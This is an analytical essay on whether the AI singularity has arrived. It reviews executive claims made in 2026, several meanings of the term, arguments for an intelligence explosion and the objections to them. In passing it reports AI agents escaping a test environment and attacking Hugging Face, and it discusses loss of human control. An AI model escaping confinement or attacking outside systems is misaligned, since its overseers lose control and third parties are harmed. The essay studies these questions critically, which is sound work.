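# Has the AI singularity arrived? The claims, the evidence that would settle them, and the case for scepticism

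## What "singularity" means and who says it has arrived

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and technological change becomes explosive, unforeseeable or uncontrollable. The idea goes back to mathematicians of the 1950s and 1960s. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or a formula stops giving an answer. For decades, the idea appeared mostly in science fiction and the work of futurists. In 2026 the heads of several companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) began to say that the singularity had started or was close. Many researchers disagreed. Some of the disagreement is about what the systems can do, but much of it comes from people using "singularity" for several different events.

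### The claims of 2026

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, made the claim first. Early in 2026 he declared that "we have entered the Singularity" and that 2026 was the year of it (Electrek, 2026). In a podcast interview of 6 January, one of the hosts remarked that self-improving AI made the future impossible to predict. Musk answered that "it's called singularity for a reason" and that he did not know what happens after the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole that no signal from inside can cross. He then added, "We're in the singularity" (The Singju Post, 2026). This exchange is the nearest he has come to defining the term. He based the claim mainly on his own astonishment, which he said he felt several times a week, and on a rough estimate that AI was improving tenfold a year.

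At the end of January, Musk pointed to a more specific development: Moltbook, a new social network where AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for their owners) could post messages to one another. Ma (2026) reports in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk to one another* that Musk replied "Yeah" to a post saying that the singularity was here, and wrote the next day that these were "just the very early stages". In a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he treated the singularity as a long period that people could be in and still have a long way to go.

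Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of the AI laboratory DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference on 19 May by saying that humanity stood at "the foothills of the singularity". When Albergotti (2026) asked him about the remark a few hours later, in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, he pointed to agents starting to be useful, AI coding starting to work properly, and faster progress in parts of science and mathematics. He said he interprets the word to mean "the era that we're in". In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he conceded that his terms were "a little bit provocative" and said he had chosen them to make governments and economists prepare. He still expected human-level AI around 2030, with 2029 a possibility.

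Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, went further in July. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on the podcast *Relentless*, on July 25 according to Asia Times. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he compared the present with a decade ago, when he and his colleagues talked about superintelligent AI over lunch without expecting to see it. His reported remarks do not include a definition. Journalists linked them to an incident that month in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Musk soon made the same claim in a post quoted in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*: "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." According to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, he was referring to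 AI systems that had hacked outside computers and solved open problems in mathematics. He did not define the word there either.

The latest claim came on 22 November, when Musk wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity," according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. He was replying to a joke about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, two days after an Anthropic researcher announced a proof made with the company's model Claude. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that the post named no system and offered no specific evidence.

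No single meaning easily fits all of Musk's statements. In the January interview he said he was already in the singularity, but he expected human-level AI to arrive later and AI to exceed all humans combined only by 2030. In November he welcomed people to the singularity because, he said, superintelligence had arrived. Other company heads avoid the word. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers "the AI exponential", according to Axios, and The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dismissed the discussion as "made up".

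In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that, as far as he knows, none of the claimants has said what he means by the term, and hardly anyone has asked. That is a little too strong, since Musk's remark about the event horizon is a partial definition and Hassabis did supply one. But if "singularity" means "the era that we're in", no fact about AI could show that it hasn't arrived. The news reports also define the term differently. Live Science describes a threshold past which people cannot predict the technology. Ma describes the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and control, Axios the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, and The Week the point at which people can no longer keep up with AI's improvement of itself.

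### Models, agents and levels of ability

Most of the systems in question are built around a large language model, a neural network trained on text, and often images, that continues a sequence by repeatedly adding a fragment likely to come next. The model only produces output, so to make it act, engineers surround it with a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and prompts. They then run it in a loop as an agent, which plans a step, uses a tool such as a web browser, sees the result and continues towards the goal. The bots on Moltbook were agents based on software by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, which can manage a calendar, shop online, read files and send email. Google showed a more ambitious case in May, when its Antigravity 2.0 product built a computer operating system for less than $1,000, a job that Albergotti says would once have taken teams of engineers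 months. A better harness can get much more out of the same model, so an impressive result alone is not enough to tell which of the two has improved.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. Neither has an agreed threshold (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026), and researchers differ on how to measure progress towards them.

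Both terms name a level of ability, whereas recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps more. If that process is strong enough to make progress accelerate sharply, the result is an intelligence explosion. A system might match people at everything and still improve no faster than its makers' budgets allow. A system that drives badly and has no common sense might still be good enough at AI research to start the process.

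### Five senses of the word

People use "singularity" to mean at least five different events. These are easy to confuse because some could cause others, but evidence for one is often not evidence for another. For instance, humans could lose control of mediocre software without any acceleration, and a laboratory could in principle supervise an intelligence explosion from start to finish.

#### Runaway self-improvement

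In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. "There would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'," he wrote, in the passage that Marcus quotes. Evidence that this had begun would be a sequence of AI systems in which each did more of the work of building its successor, people did less, and progress sped up as a result. If AI writes most of a company's code but progress continues at the old rate, an intelligence explosion has not begun. Even if progress does speed up, the cause might be more money and more chips.

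Ordinary productivity gains fall well short of a singularity. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that using tools to make better tools is as old as flint, and in computing as old as compilers, the programs that turn written code into machine instructions. Programmers have used compilers to build better compilers for decades without causing an intelligence explosion. The claimants' own descriptions are also modest. Hassabis described "soft self-improvement" to Axios, meaning that coding agents make engineers much more productive. After Altman's July remark, Axios reported that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week, sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but adds that current systems do not learn from experience in a lasting way.

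#### The end of foreseeability

This sense is usually traced to the mathematician John von Neumann, though we know his remark only second-hand. In a 1958 obituary, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its modern form in a 1993 essay. He argued that our existing models of the future no longer apply once minds greater than ours drive events. He expected the change to come faster than any earlier technical revolution, and thought the event that set it off would probably be unexpected, "perhaps even to the researchers involved".

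Surprises do not establish that the singularity has arrived in this sense, since history is full of them, and a single unexpected proof or break-in shows only that somebody's forecast was wrong. Better evidence would be a general collapse of forecasting, in which people with good records on one-year and five-year questions began to do no better than chance in many fields at once, and did not recover as they learned. Marcus does not think that this has happened. Musk's claims in the January interview are also hard to reconcile with each other. Soon after saying that he could not see past the event horizon and that we were already in the singularity, he forecast that robots would be better than the best human surgeons within about three years. It would be more defensible to claim that the abilities of machines are predictable and only their consequences for society are not, but he did not make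 that narrower claim.

#### Loss of human control

No single text founded this sense, although Good had already considered it. He said that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group gave Quiroz-Gutierrez rough criteria for it. An AI system would have to escape its confinement, set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. The clearest sign would be a system that capable people tried to stop and could not, for so long that slowness could not explain the failure. An escape from a badly secured test does not meet that standard. In the Hugging Face case, Jackson said, the agents were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

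Musk has also raised a different worry in discussing the singularity. In the January interview he said that he had once advised slowing AI down but had decided this was pointless, and now believed he could take part but not stop it. On this view, every machine can be switched off, but nobody will do it because competitors would carry on. Marcus accepts the description but disputes the conclusion. "We can still perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to," he writes, and he blames greed for the fact that companies do not. A race that no participant can stop alone is a serious but old problem of control. Arms races had the same structure without any intelligent machines, so finding one in the AI industry is weak evidence that a singularity has begun.

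#### The merger of humans and machines

The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised the word with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He predicted human-level AI around 2029 and accelerating change that would lead people to merge with computers around 2045. Marcus cites a later interview in which Kurzweil describes the singularity as the moment when people merge with AI through brain-to-computer interfaces and become "much smarter". This definition may be the easiest of the five to check. Healthy people would have to think measurably better with such interfaces than without them, and enough people would have to use them to change society. Implants that restore movement or speech to patients do not qualify, and neither does heavy use of a chatbot, which leaves the brain as it was. None of the 2026 claims is based on interfaces that make healthy people smarter.

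#### An infinite value in a growth equation

In mathematics, a singularity can be a point where an equation reaches infinity. Suppose a quantity doubles in one year, again in the next half-year, again in the next quarter, and so on. The intervals 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to two years, so the quantity doubles infinitely many times in that period and the equation reaches infinity on a definite date. In a well-known example from 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such an equation to estimates of world population and found that it became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date passed nine days before Musk's latest post, and the prediction did not come true. The population's growth rate had peaked in the 1960s.

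No instrument can record an infinite value, so anyone looking for a singularity could at most observe doubling times that keep shrinking over many doublings, on a scale whose units keep the same meaning throughout. This would show only that the equation had held so far. As with population, some limit that the equation leaves out must interrupt this pattern before the value becomes infinite. Growth with a constant doubling time does not count, however fast it is, because it gives a finite value on every date.

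### Altman's gradual version

Altman's July claim makes more sense alongside *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), an essay he published a year earlier. It begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," and Altman adds that humanity is close to building digital superintelligence. Fortune (2025) took the event horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself, though Altman's sentence does not mention self-improvement. He then concedes that robots are not yet walking the streets, that people still die of disease and that most of us do not talk to AI all day. He describes the change as coming in steps, with people getting used to each step before the next arrives.

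This version is difficult to test. Daily life looks normal, as the theory predicts, and when a new ability appears, as Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, it can serve as another sign that the transformation is under way. A long stall would still count against the claim that a takeoff has already started. The essay also forecasts systems that work out novel insights in 2026, and perhaps robots that do useful tasks in the physical world in 2027. These forecasts could fail, but their success would be little evidence of a singularity, because someone who expects fast but ordinary technical progress would expect much the same products at much the same time.

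Bostrom offers a partial defence of Altman's claim. The Week quotes his comparison with a person who falls into a black hole and crosses the event horizon, cut off for ever from the rest of the universe, while "everything still seems the same as before". So the calm of 2026 cannot refute Altman. But a black hole's event horizon is exactly defined as the boundary from within which nothing can escape, and physicists can calculate where it lies whatever the traveller notices. Altman's essay gives no equivalent definition. To give the metaphor content, he would have to say what people could have undone before the horizon and cannot undo now.

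The technology executive Robert Szczerba, whom The Week also quotes, accepts that a "gentler singularity" may be under way as AI reshapes work and research, but finds no evidence of a runaway cycle beyond human control. His position is consistent, because the gradual version is a weak claim that one can accept while rejecting all five senses of "singularity". *Thanks For the Memos*, a passage-by-passage reply to the essay, objects for a different reason. It calls the essay an attempt to persuade readers that everything will be fine when the default outcome is that things go badly. If that is right, the essay is wrong to call the singularity "gentle", but the singularity itself may still be real.

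### Why every point on an exponential curve looks like a turning point

People who say the singularity has arrived often argue that progress was slow for decades and is now overwhelming. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Live Science that this impression is worthless as evidence. From anywhere on an exponential curve, he said, things look "impossibly steep in front of you and irrelevantly flat behind you". Altman makes much the same point about the curve in his essay, so it is odd for him to later single out the present as "the moment".

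The algebra is short. Let a quantity double every *d* years, so that its value at time *t* is f(t) = A × 2^(t/d), where A is the value at the start. An observer at time *s* looks *u* years ahead, or back if *u* is negative. The value there is

f(s + u) = A × 2^((s + u)/d) = f(s) × 2^(u/d).

The observer's date *s* appears only in f(s), the present level. If the observer measures everything as a multiple of that level, *s* drops out, and the curve looks the same from every date.

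Take a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year, and three observers who each look three years back and three years ahead:

| Observer's date | Three years earlier | Now | Three years later | As multiples of "now" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 4 | 32 | 256 | ⅛, 1, 8 |
| Year 10 | 128 | 1,024 | 8,192 | ⅛, 1, 8 |
| Year 15 | 4,096 | 32,768 | 262,144 | ⅛, 1, 8 |

All three observers see much smaller values behind them and much larger ones ahead. Each can also truthfully say that the coming year will add as much as all previous growth combined, because the quantity doubles every year. The curve has no turning point, so the observer in year 5 has as much reason to announce one as the observer in year 15. Amodei's phrase "the AI exponential" is more careful in this respect, because it describes the shape of the growth without singling out a date.

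Seth's argument shows that the curve's shape alone can't establish a turning point, but a smooth curve can still cross a level that matters. Suppose that AI can take over AI research once the quantity in the table reaches 1,000. Year 10 is then a real turning point, but finding it would require studying what AI research involves, because nothing in the curve's shape marks it. The argument also doesn't support expecting progress to level off soon, since growth that will later flatten can look exponential for a long time.

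It also applies only while the doubling time is constant. If the doubling time were shrinking, the last column of the table would change from row to row, and the observer in year 15 would see more than an eightfold rise ahead. Someone on the curve could detect this by timing successive doublings, but not just by noticing that the curve is steep.

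## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

Of the five senses, runaway self-improvement has the most developed argument behind it. I. J. Good gave the original version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). With its steps numbered, and with "ultraintelligent" meaning far better than any person at every intellectual activity, it runs:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
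2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines can design better ones still, and the process repeats.

Premise 2 is hard to deny if "designing" means only thinking. But building a new AI model also takes chips, electricity and weeks of computation, which intelligence alone cannot supply. Good also compared his machine with individual people, whereas large organisations build today's AI, so a machine could outperform every individual researcher and still be less capable than a whole laboratory.

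Step 3 follows from the first two, but step 4 needs more than Good supplied. If people built the machine and it designs better than they do, it can build something better than itself. For this to repeat, each successor has to be a better designer as well as more intelligent. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good left this repetition implicit. Good also didn't say how large each round of improvement would be or how long it would take.

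### Chalmers's stricter version

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that an opponent would have to say which step fails. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

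1. Unless a defeater intervenes, someone will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, on the same condition.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, again on that condition.

It follows that, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long. Here "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so forty years of progress under human supervision would be consistent with the argument, which claims much less than Musk and Altman do.

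A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers's examples are disasters, a shortage of resources, unwillingness and deliberate prevention. He does not count everything that could prevent a singularity as a defeater, because the conclusion would then be close to trivial. The argument is wrong if AI+ turns out to be unable to design anything better than itself, but not if a nuclear war halts research.

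Chalmers supports the first premise mainly by arguing that the brain appears to be a machine, which people could in principle emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. But in 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers asks whether the method is "extendible", meaning that its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction doesn't qualify, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Engineers can extend machine learning by improving the learning algorithm or training for longer. Large language models are built with machine learning, so this premise looks more plausible now than it did in 2010, when brain emulation was still a serious candidate for the first AI.

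The computer scientist Toby Walsh objects that such reasoning confuses the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at it, according to *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a reply to him. A program that beats every human at chess cannot necessarily write a better chess program. Walsh's point is right, but it barely weakens the second premise, because people can still do the improving at that stage. It matters for the third premise, which requires machines to do that work.

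### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers's third premise rests on his proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also states the thesis without the word "intelligence". Let G(x) measure some capacity of a system x, such as programming ability, and let G′(x) be the highest level of G in any system that x can create. The thesis is then that if one system has *k* times the G of another, it has at least *k* times the G′.

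Call humanity AI₀, and suppose that it can create a system AI₁ whose capacity is δ times its own, where δ is greater than 1. By the thesis,

G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G′(AI₀) ≥ δ × G(AI₁).

So AI₁ can create an AI₂ that exceeds AI₁ by at least the same factor. Repeating the step *n* times gives

G(AIₙ) ≥ δⁿ × G(AI₀).

If each generation improves on the last by 10 per cent, the capacity passes a hundred times the human level after 49 generations, or after seven if it doubles each time. The thesis has to hold only for that many generations and for one type of system, so an upper limit far above human ability would not refute it.

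This version also answers an objection that Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter raise in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI ‘singularity’?* (2026). They deny that humans and machines can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. They may well be right, but one capacity that can be used to improve itself is enough to start an explosion. As Chalmers says, how much else would improve with it remains open. Programming ability could increase enormously while the ability to make peace, or to treat patients, hardly improved.

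Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. A 10 per cent gain in intelligence might yield a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Even if this continued for ever, the total gain would be only about 21 per cent. Walsh makes the same point in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) with a system that improves itself infinitely many times, each time by half as much as before, but never more than doubles its intelligence.

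Chalmers responds by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that a fairly small difference in design ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this comparison is not enough, for two reasons. It covers only a single moment at the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. It also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Both criticisms seem correct. The proof is valid, but Chalmers's paper gives almost no evidence for the thesis the proof starts from.

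### How AI can help to build AI without accelerating progress

Suppose people need 24 months to build the next generation of AI without help from AI, and this new AI then helps with the research. The table shows how many months each generation takes in three cases. In the first, the new AI doubles the speed of research, and later generations add no further speed. In the second, every generation doubles the speed again. In the third, every generation doubles the speed, but each successor also takes twice as much research as the one before.

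| Generation | One doubling only | A doubling at every generation | A doubling at every generation, with twice the research needed each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 24 |
| 4 | 12 | 3 | 24 |
| 5 | 12 | 1.5 | 24 |
| Total | 72 | 46.5 | 120 |

AI helps build AI in all three columns, but progress keeps accelerating only in the second. There the total time approaches 48 months but never reaches it. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and quotes a version of it from a 1996 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the first column, progress speeds up once and then holds that speed. In the third, AI helps as much as in the second, but the harder problems completely cancel out its effect.

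The first two columns are also identical up to the end of the second generation, so a laboratory's report that AI has doubled the speed of its research fits both. Only results from later generations can distinguish them. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for every case of this kind, including those where people still do almost all the work and those where the gains soon fizzle out, so the phrase alone does not imply an explosion.

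### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he challenges the growth assumptions. His definition of the singularity hypothesis requires the intelligence of self-improving machines to grow at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude, until the machines control human destiny. He says that this is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders have not produced evidence to match, though he does not call it impossible.

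#### Falling research productivity

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, because the easiest discoveries are made first and the remaining ones are harder. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, in line with Moore's law, but the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) cites an estimate that research productivity across the economy halves about every 13 years. Thorstad argues that artificial researchers would face the same decline because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them.

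The case of chips can support either side, however. Moore's law held for decades because research effort grew about as fast as its productivity fell. In an intelligence explosion, better AI would supply the extra effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes the growing difficulty of finding ideas in its model and still finds an explosion whenever a version of the returns ratio (the effect of extra research effort relative to how fast ideas get harder to find) is above one. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the parallel debate about economic growth, gives a low probability that the difficulty of research will be a decisive obstacle, but notes that there is little evidence on the point. Both sides accept that research productivity falls, but they disagree about whether AI can add research effort faster than that, and the record of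 human research cannot settle the question.

#### Bottlenecks

If a process spends a tenth of its time on steps that a machine cannot speed up, the whole process can go at most ten times faster, however fast the other steps become. Thorstad expects AI research to contain such steps, since better hardware requires mines, factories, equipment and power supplies.

A tenfold speed-up would still fit ten years of progress into one, so a bottleneck of this size allows a very large change but not an endless one. The bottleneck might also shrink. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, research capacity eventually grows either at the rate of effective computing power or at the rate at which the limit set by human-only tasks rises as their share shrinks, whichever is slower. In this model, how fast the share of those tasks falls matters more than the fact that some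 remain.

#### Physical limits

Thorstad notes that today's best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that packing them more tightly makes chips overheat. Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits but sees little reason to think that human thought is close to them. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) also states that physics will probably prevent a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. That limit does not count against an intelligence explosion that stops far above the human level.

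Thorstad argues more convincingly that getting round each limit takes time, during which growth slows. This applies most clearly to hardware. But some recent models hold the supply of chips fixed and let AI improve only the efficiency of its software, so a shortage of better transistors would not stop growth in those models. Software may have limits of its own, and Thorstad suspects that some long-studied algorithms are already close to the best possible.

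#### Small gains from large inputs

Thorstad also cites research showing that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

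This objection depends on the scale. In chess's Elo ratings, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one, so a rating that rises linearly means odds that rise exponentially. Chalmers had already conceded that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, such as its logarithm, on which it fails. Linear gains therefore don't refute the hypothesis, but Thorstad can fairly ask its defenders for a scale on which intelligence grows in proportion and that growth is meaningful. The natural choice would be the ability to do AI research, which none of the five tasks measures.

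#### Bostrom's model

Thorstad is most convincing against Nick Bostrom, who proposed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the effort that each unit of improvement takes. If optimisation power grows in proportion to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows only exponentially. Bostrom gets growth that reaches infinity on a finite date by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He supports this with Moore's law, arguing that if a constant effort doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months, each further unit of capacity must have become easier to add. But keeping the doublings going took an enormous increase in research effort, which suggests that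 improving chips became harder.

#### A weaker hypothesis

Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson reply to Thorstad and other critics in *Rebooting the singularity*. They distinguish a weak from a strong version of the hypothesis and argue that the weak one is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version, using evidence on progress in machine learning and their own mathematical model. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concludes in its abstract that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change what AI can do within a short time, in ways that matter for safety.

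The weak version claims much less. Thorstad says that falling productivity may be no great threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or jump" beyond current knowledge, so he and his critics may disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. He denies that there would be a long run of improvement, so defending a short one does not answer his objection.

In an online forum discussion of the paper, one reader challenged a more specific assumption that its model depends on, that the research AI can do grows in proportion to the effective computing power behind it. The reader objected that copies of a model are identical, so running five of them will not produce ideas five times as good. Kirk-Giannini answered with an imaginary researcher called Ava. Copies of Ava would start with the same ideas, but they could retrain and work on different problems, while a company that hires more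 and more humans has to settle for weaker candidates. The reader replied that a firm staffed entirely by Avas would have all her blind spots. Nobody has tested this with human-level AI researchers, and both effects are plausible. Each copy would probably add nearly its full value if there were only a few, but might not if there were a million.

Thorstad's very low starting probability for an intelligence explosion does not seem to be widely shared among AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed researchers about the feedback argument. Most thought there was at least a roughly even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of human-level AI. The median answer to a separate question, about explosive progress within two years, was 20 per cent. These opinions are not evidence that the feedback loop is strong.

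### The compiler objection

Jon Crowcroft compared AI that improves AI with compilers and flint tools, and said that such feedback loops are ordinary. He also told Live Science that the point at which AI improvements come mainly from AI coding and optimising itself is "certainly a thing slowly arriving".

Compilers show why some self-improvement loops stop. Suppose a programmer writes a compiler that produces faster code, and builds it with the old compiler. This new compiler produces fast code but itself runs slowly, because the old one built it. If it then compiles its own source code, the result is a compiler that also runs fast. A third pass normally produces the same program again, so further gains require a person to think of a better way to compile.

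So the objection refutes the argument that a loop is enough to cause an explosion. It would also refute Good's argument if AI, like a compiler, only sped up the work while people supplied all the ideas. But Good's machine is better than people at design, so it would supply the ideas itself. We can't tell from the history of compilers whether AI can do that.

### Loops that people start

The University of Sydney authors also argue that today's models cannot make themselves smarter. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and these do not change while the model runs. The model that broke into Hugging Face was identical afterwards, so it had learned nothing from the attack. Making a smarter model requires another training run, with data that people select, tens of thousands of specialist chips and a great deal of energy. They accept that models generate training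 data, tune prompts and write code for the software around them, but say that people start every loop in which this happens.

Fixed weights do not affect Good's argument, because in it the machine designs a successor. Human scientists cannot rewire their own brains at will either, and science still advances. If a model wrote the training code, chose the data and planned the experiments for the next model, the loop would run through the successor even though no model altered itself. Riemer and Peter show that the loop is not autonomous. Whether it is also weak depends on what the people in it do. Somebody who only presses a start button delays the process by a minute. If people must choose the goals, select the data and judge the results, their work may become the one-tenth that limits the speed of the rest.

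Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, goes further and doubts both the autonomy and the strength of the loop. He grants that some systems improve parts of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine repeatedly modifies its own coding software and tests the changes, some of which make it better at modifying itself further. AlphaEvolve has proposed improvements to algorithms used to train the language model it runs on. But Klainerman compares this with attempts to make life in the laboratory, where chemists can produce many of the components but cannot get them to sustain one another. He also asks what an AI would have to optimise to get from Newton's mechanics to general relativity, and expects that major advances in AI that need new ideas will still come from people for the foreseeable future.

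The analogy with living cells is a good reason not to rely on counting components, but it gives no reason to expect that AI research is as hard to make into a self-sustaining loop as chemistry. The question about relativity matters more, because although an explosion could continue for a while through better engineering, it would eventually need ideas of the kind that Klainerman says machines do not have, if Thorstad is right that the easy improvements are made first.

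If people start every loop, they can also decline to start the next one. Chalmers would call this a motivational defeater. He thinks defeaters of this kind are the most likely to prevent a singularity, though he finds it far from obvious that there will be any. When he asked cadets and staff at West Point, the consensus was that the American government would not block research that could lead to a singularity, because a foreign power would then be more likely to get there first.

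## When self-improvement runs away, and whether anyone could tell

Thorstad and his critics disagree about whether AI could add research effort faster than research gets harder. Economists have an equation relating the two, and several recent models of an intelligence explosion start from it. The equation gives a precise condition for self-improvement to run away, but someone living through the process would find it much harder to tell whether that condition holds.

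### One equation, three kinds of growth

Let A be the capability of AI systems on some numerical scale. The simplest model of self-improvement makes the speed at which A rises depend on A itself:

dA/dt = k × A^r.

Here dA/dt is how much A gains per unit of time, k sets the general pace, and r is how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, k × A^(r − 1). Only r determines whether this rate rises or falls as A grows.

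If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant and A grows exponentially. If r is above 1, each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the last, or half as long when r = 2. The doubling times then add up to a finite total, so A grows without limit as it approaches a fixed point in time, which appears on a graph as a vertical asymptote. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

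The table starts all three cases at A = 1, with k equal to 1 per year.

| Years | r = ½ | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | no value |

After three months the fastest curve is only about 5 per cent above the slowest, but it reaches infinity before the end of the year.

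### How AI labour closes the loop

This equation simply assumes a value for the exponent. To derive one from something measurable, modellers borrow from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed in 1995 that progress depends on research effort E and on how much people have already discovered:

dA/dt = c × A^(1 − β) × E^λ.

The constant c again sets the overall speed of progress. The parameter λ (lambda) describes the returns to extra effort. If λ is 1, twice the effort makes progress twice as fast. If it is lower, some of the extra effort is wasted because researchers duplicate one another's work. The parameter β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a team of constant size would keep improving A by the same percentage every year. If β were 1, the same team would add the same absolute amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of A.

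So for any β above zero, A grows more slowly than exponentially if effort stays constant. To keep A doubling at a steady pace, effort has to double β/λ times for every doubling of A. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going this way, by doing ever more research.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Effort then depends on how many AI researchers the available chips can run. If the supply of chips is fixed and the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips run twice as many of them, so E rises in proportion to A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

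dA/dt = c′ × A^(1 + λ − β),

where c′ is a new constant. This is the first equation again, and it runs away when λ is greater than β.

Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, while other authors use it for the returns ratio, λ/β. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ > β, but their values can differ. With λ = 1 and β = ½, for example, the exponent is 1.5 and the ratio is 2. From here on, r means the ratio λ/β, which is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of research effort when both grow steadily.

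Ord also points out that A in this version measures the efficiency of software, not its intelligence. The model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, in which no individual AI researcher becomes more intelligent. He thinks the model may be a lower bound, since AI could also spend some of its effort on making its successors more intelligent, but it doesn't describe an intelligence explosion.

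### A blow-up after 16.7 months

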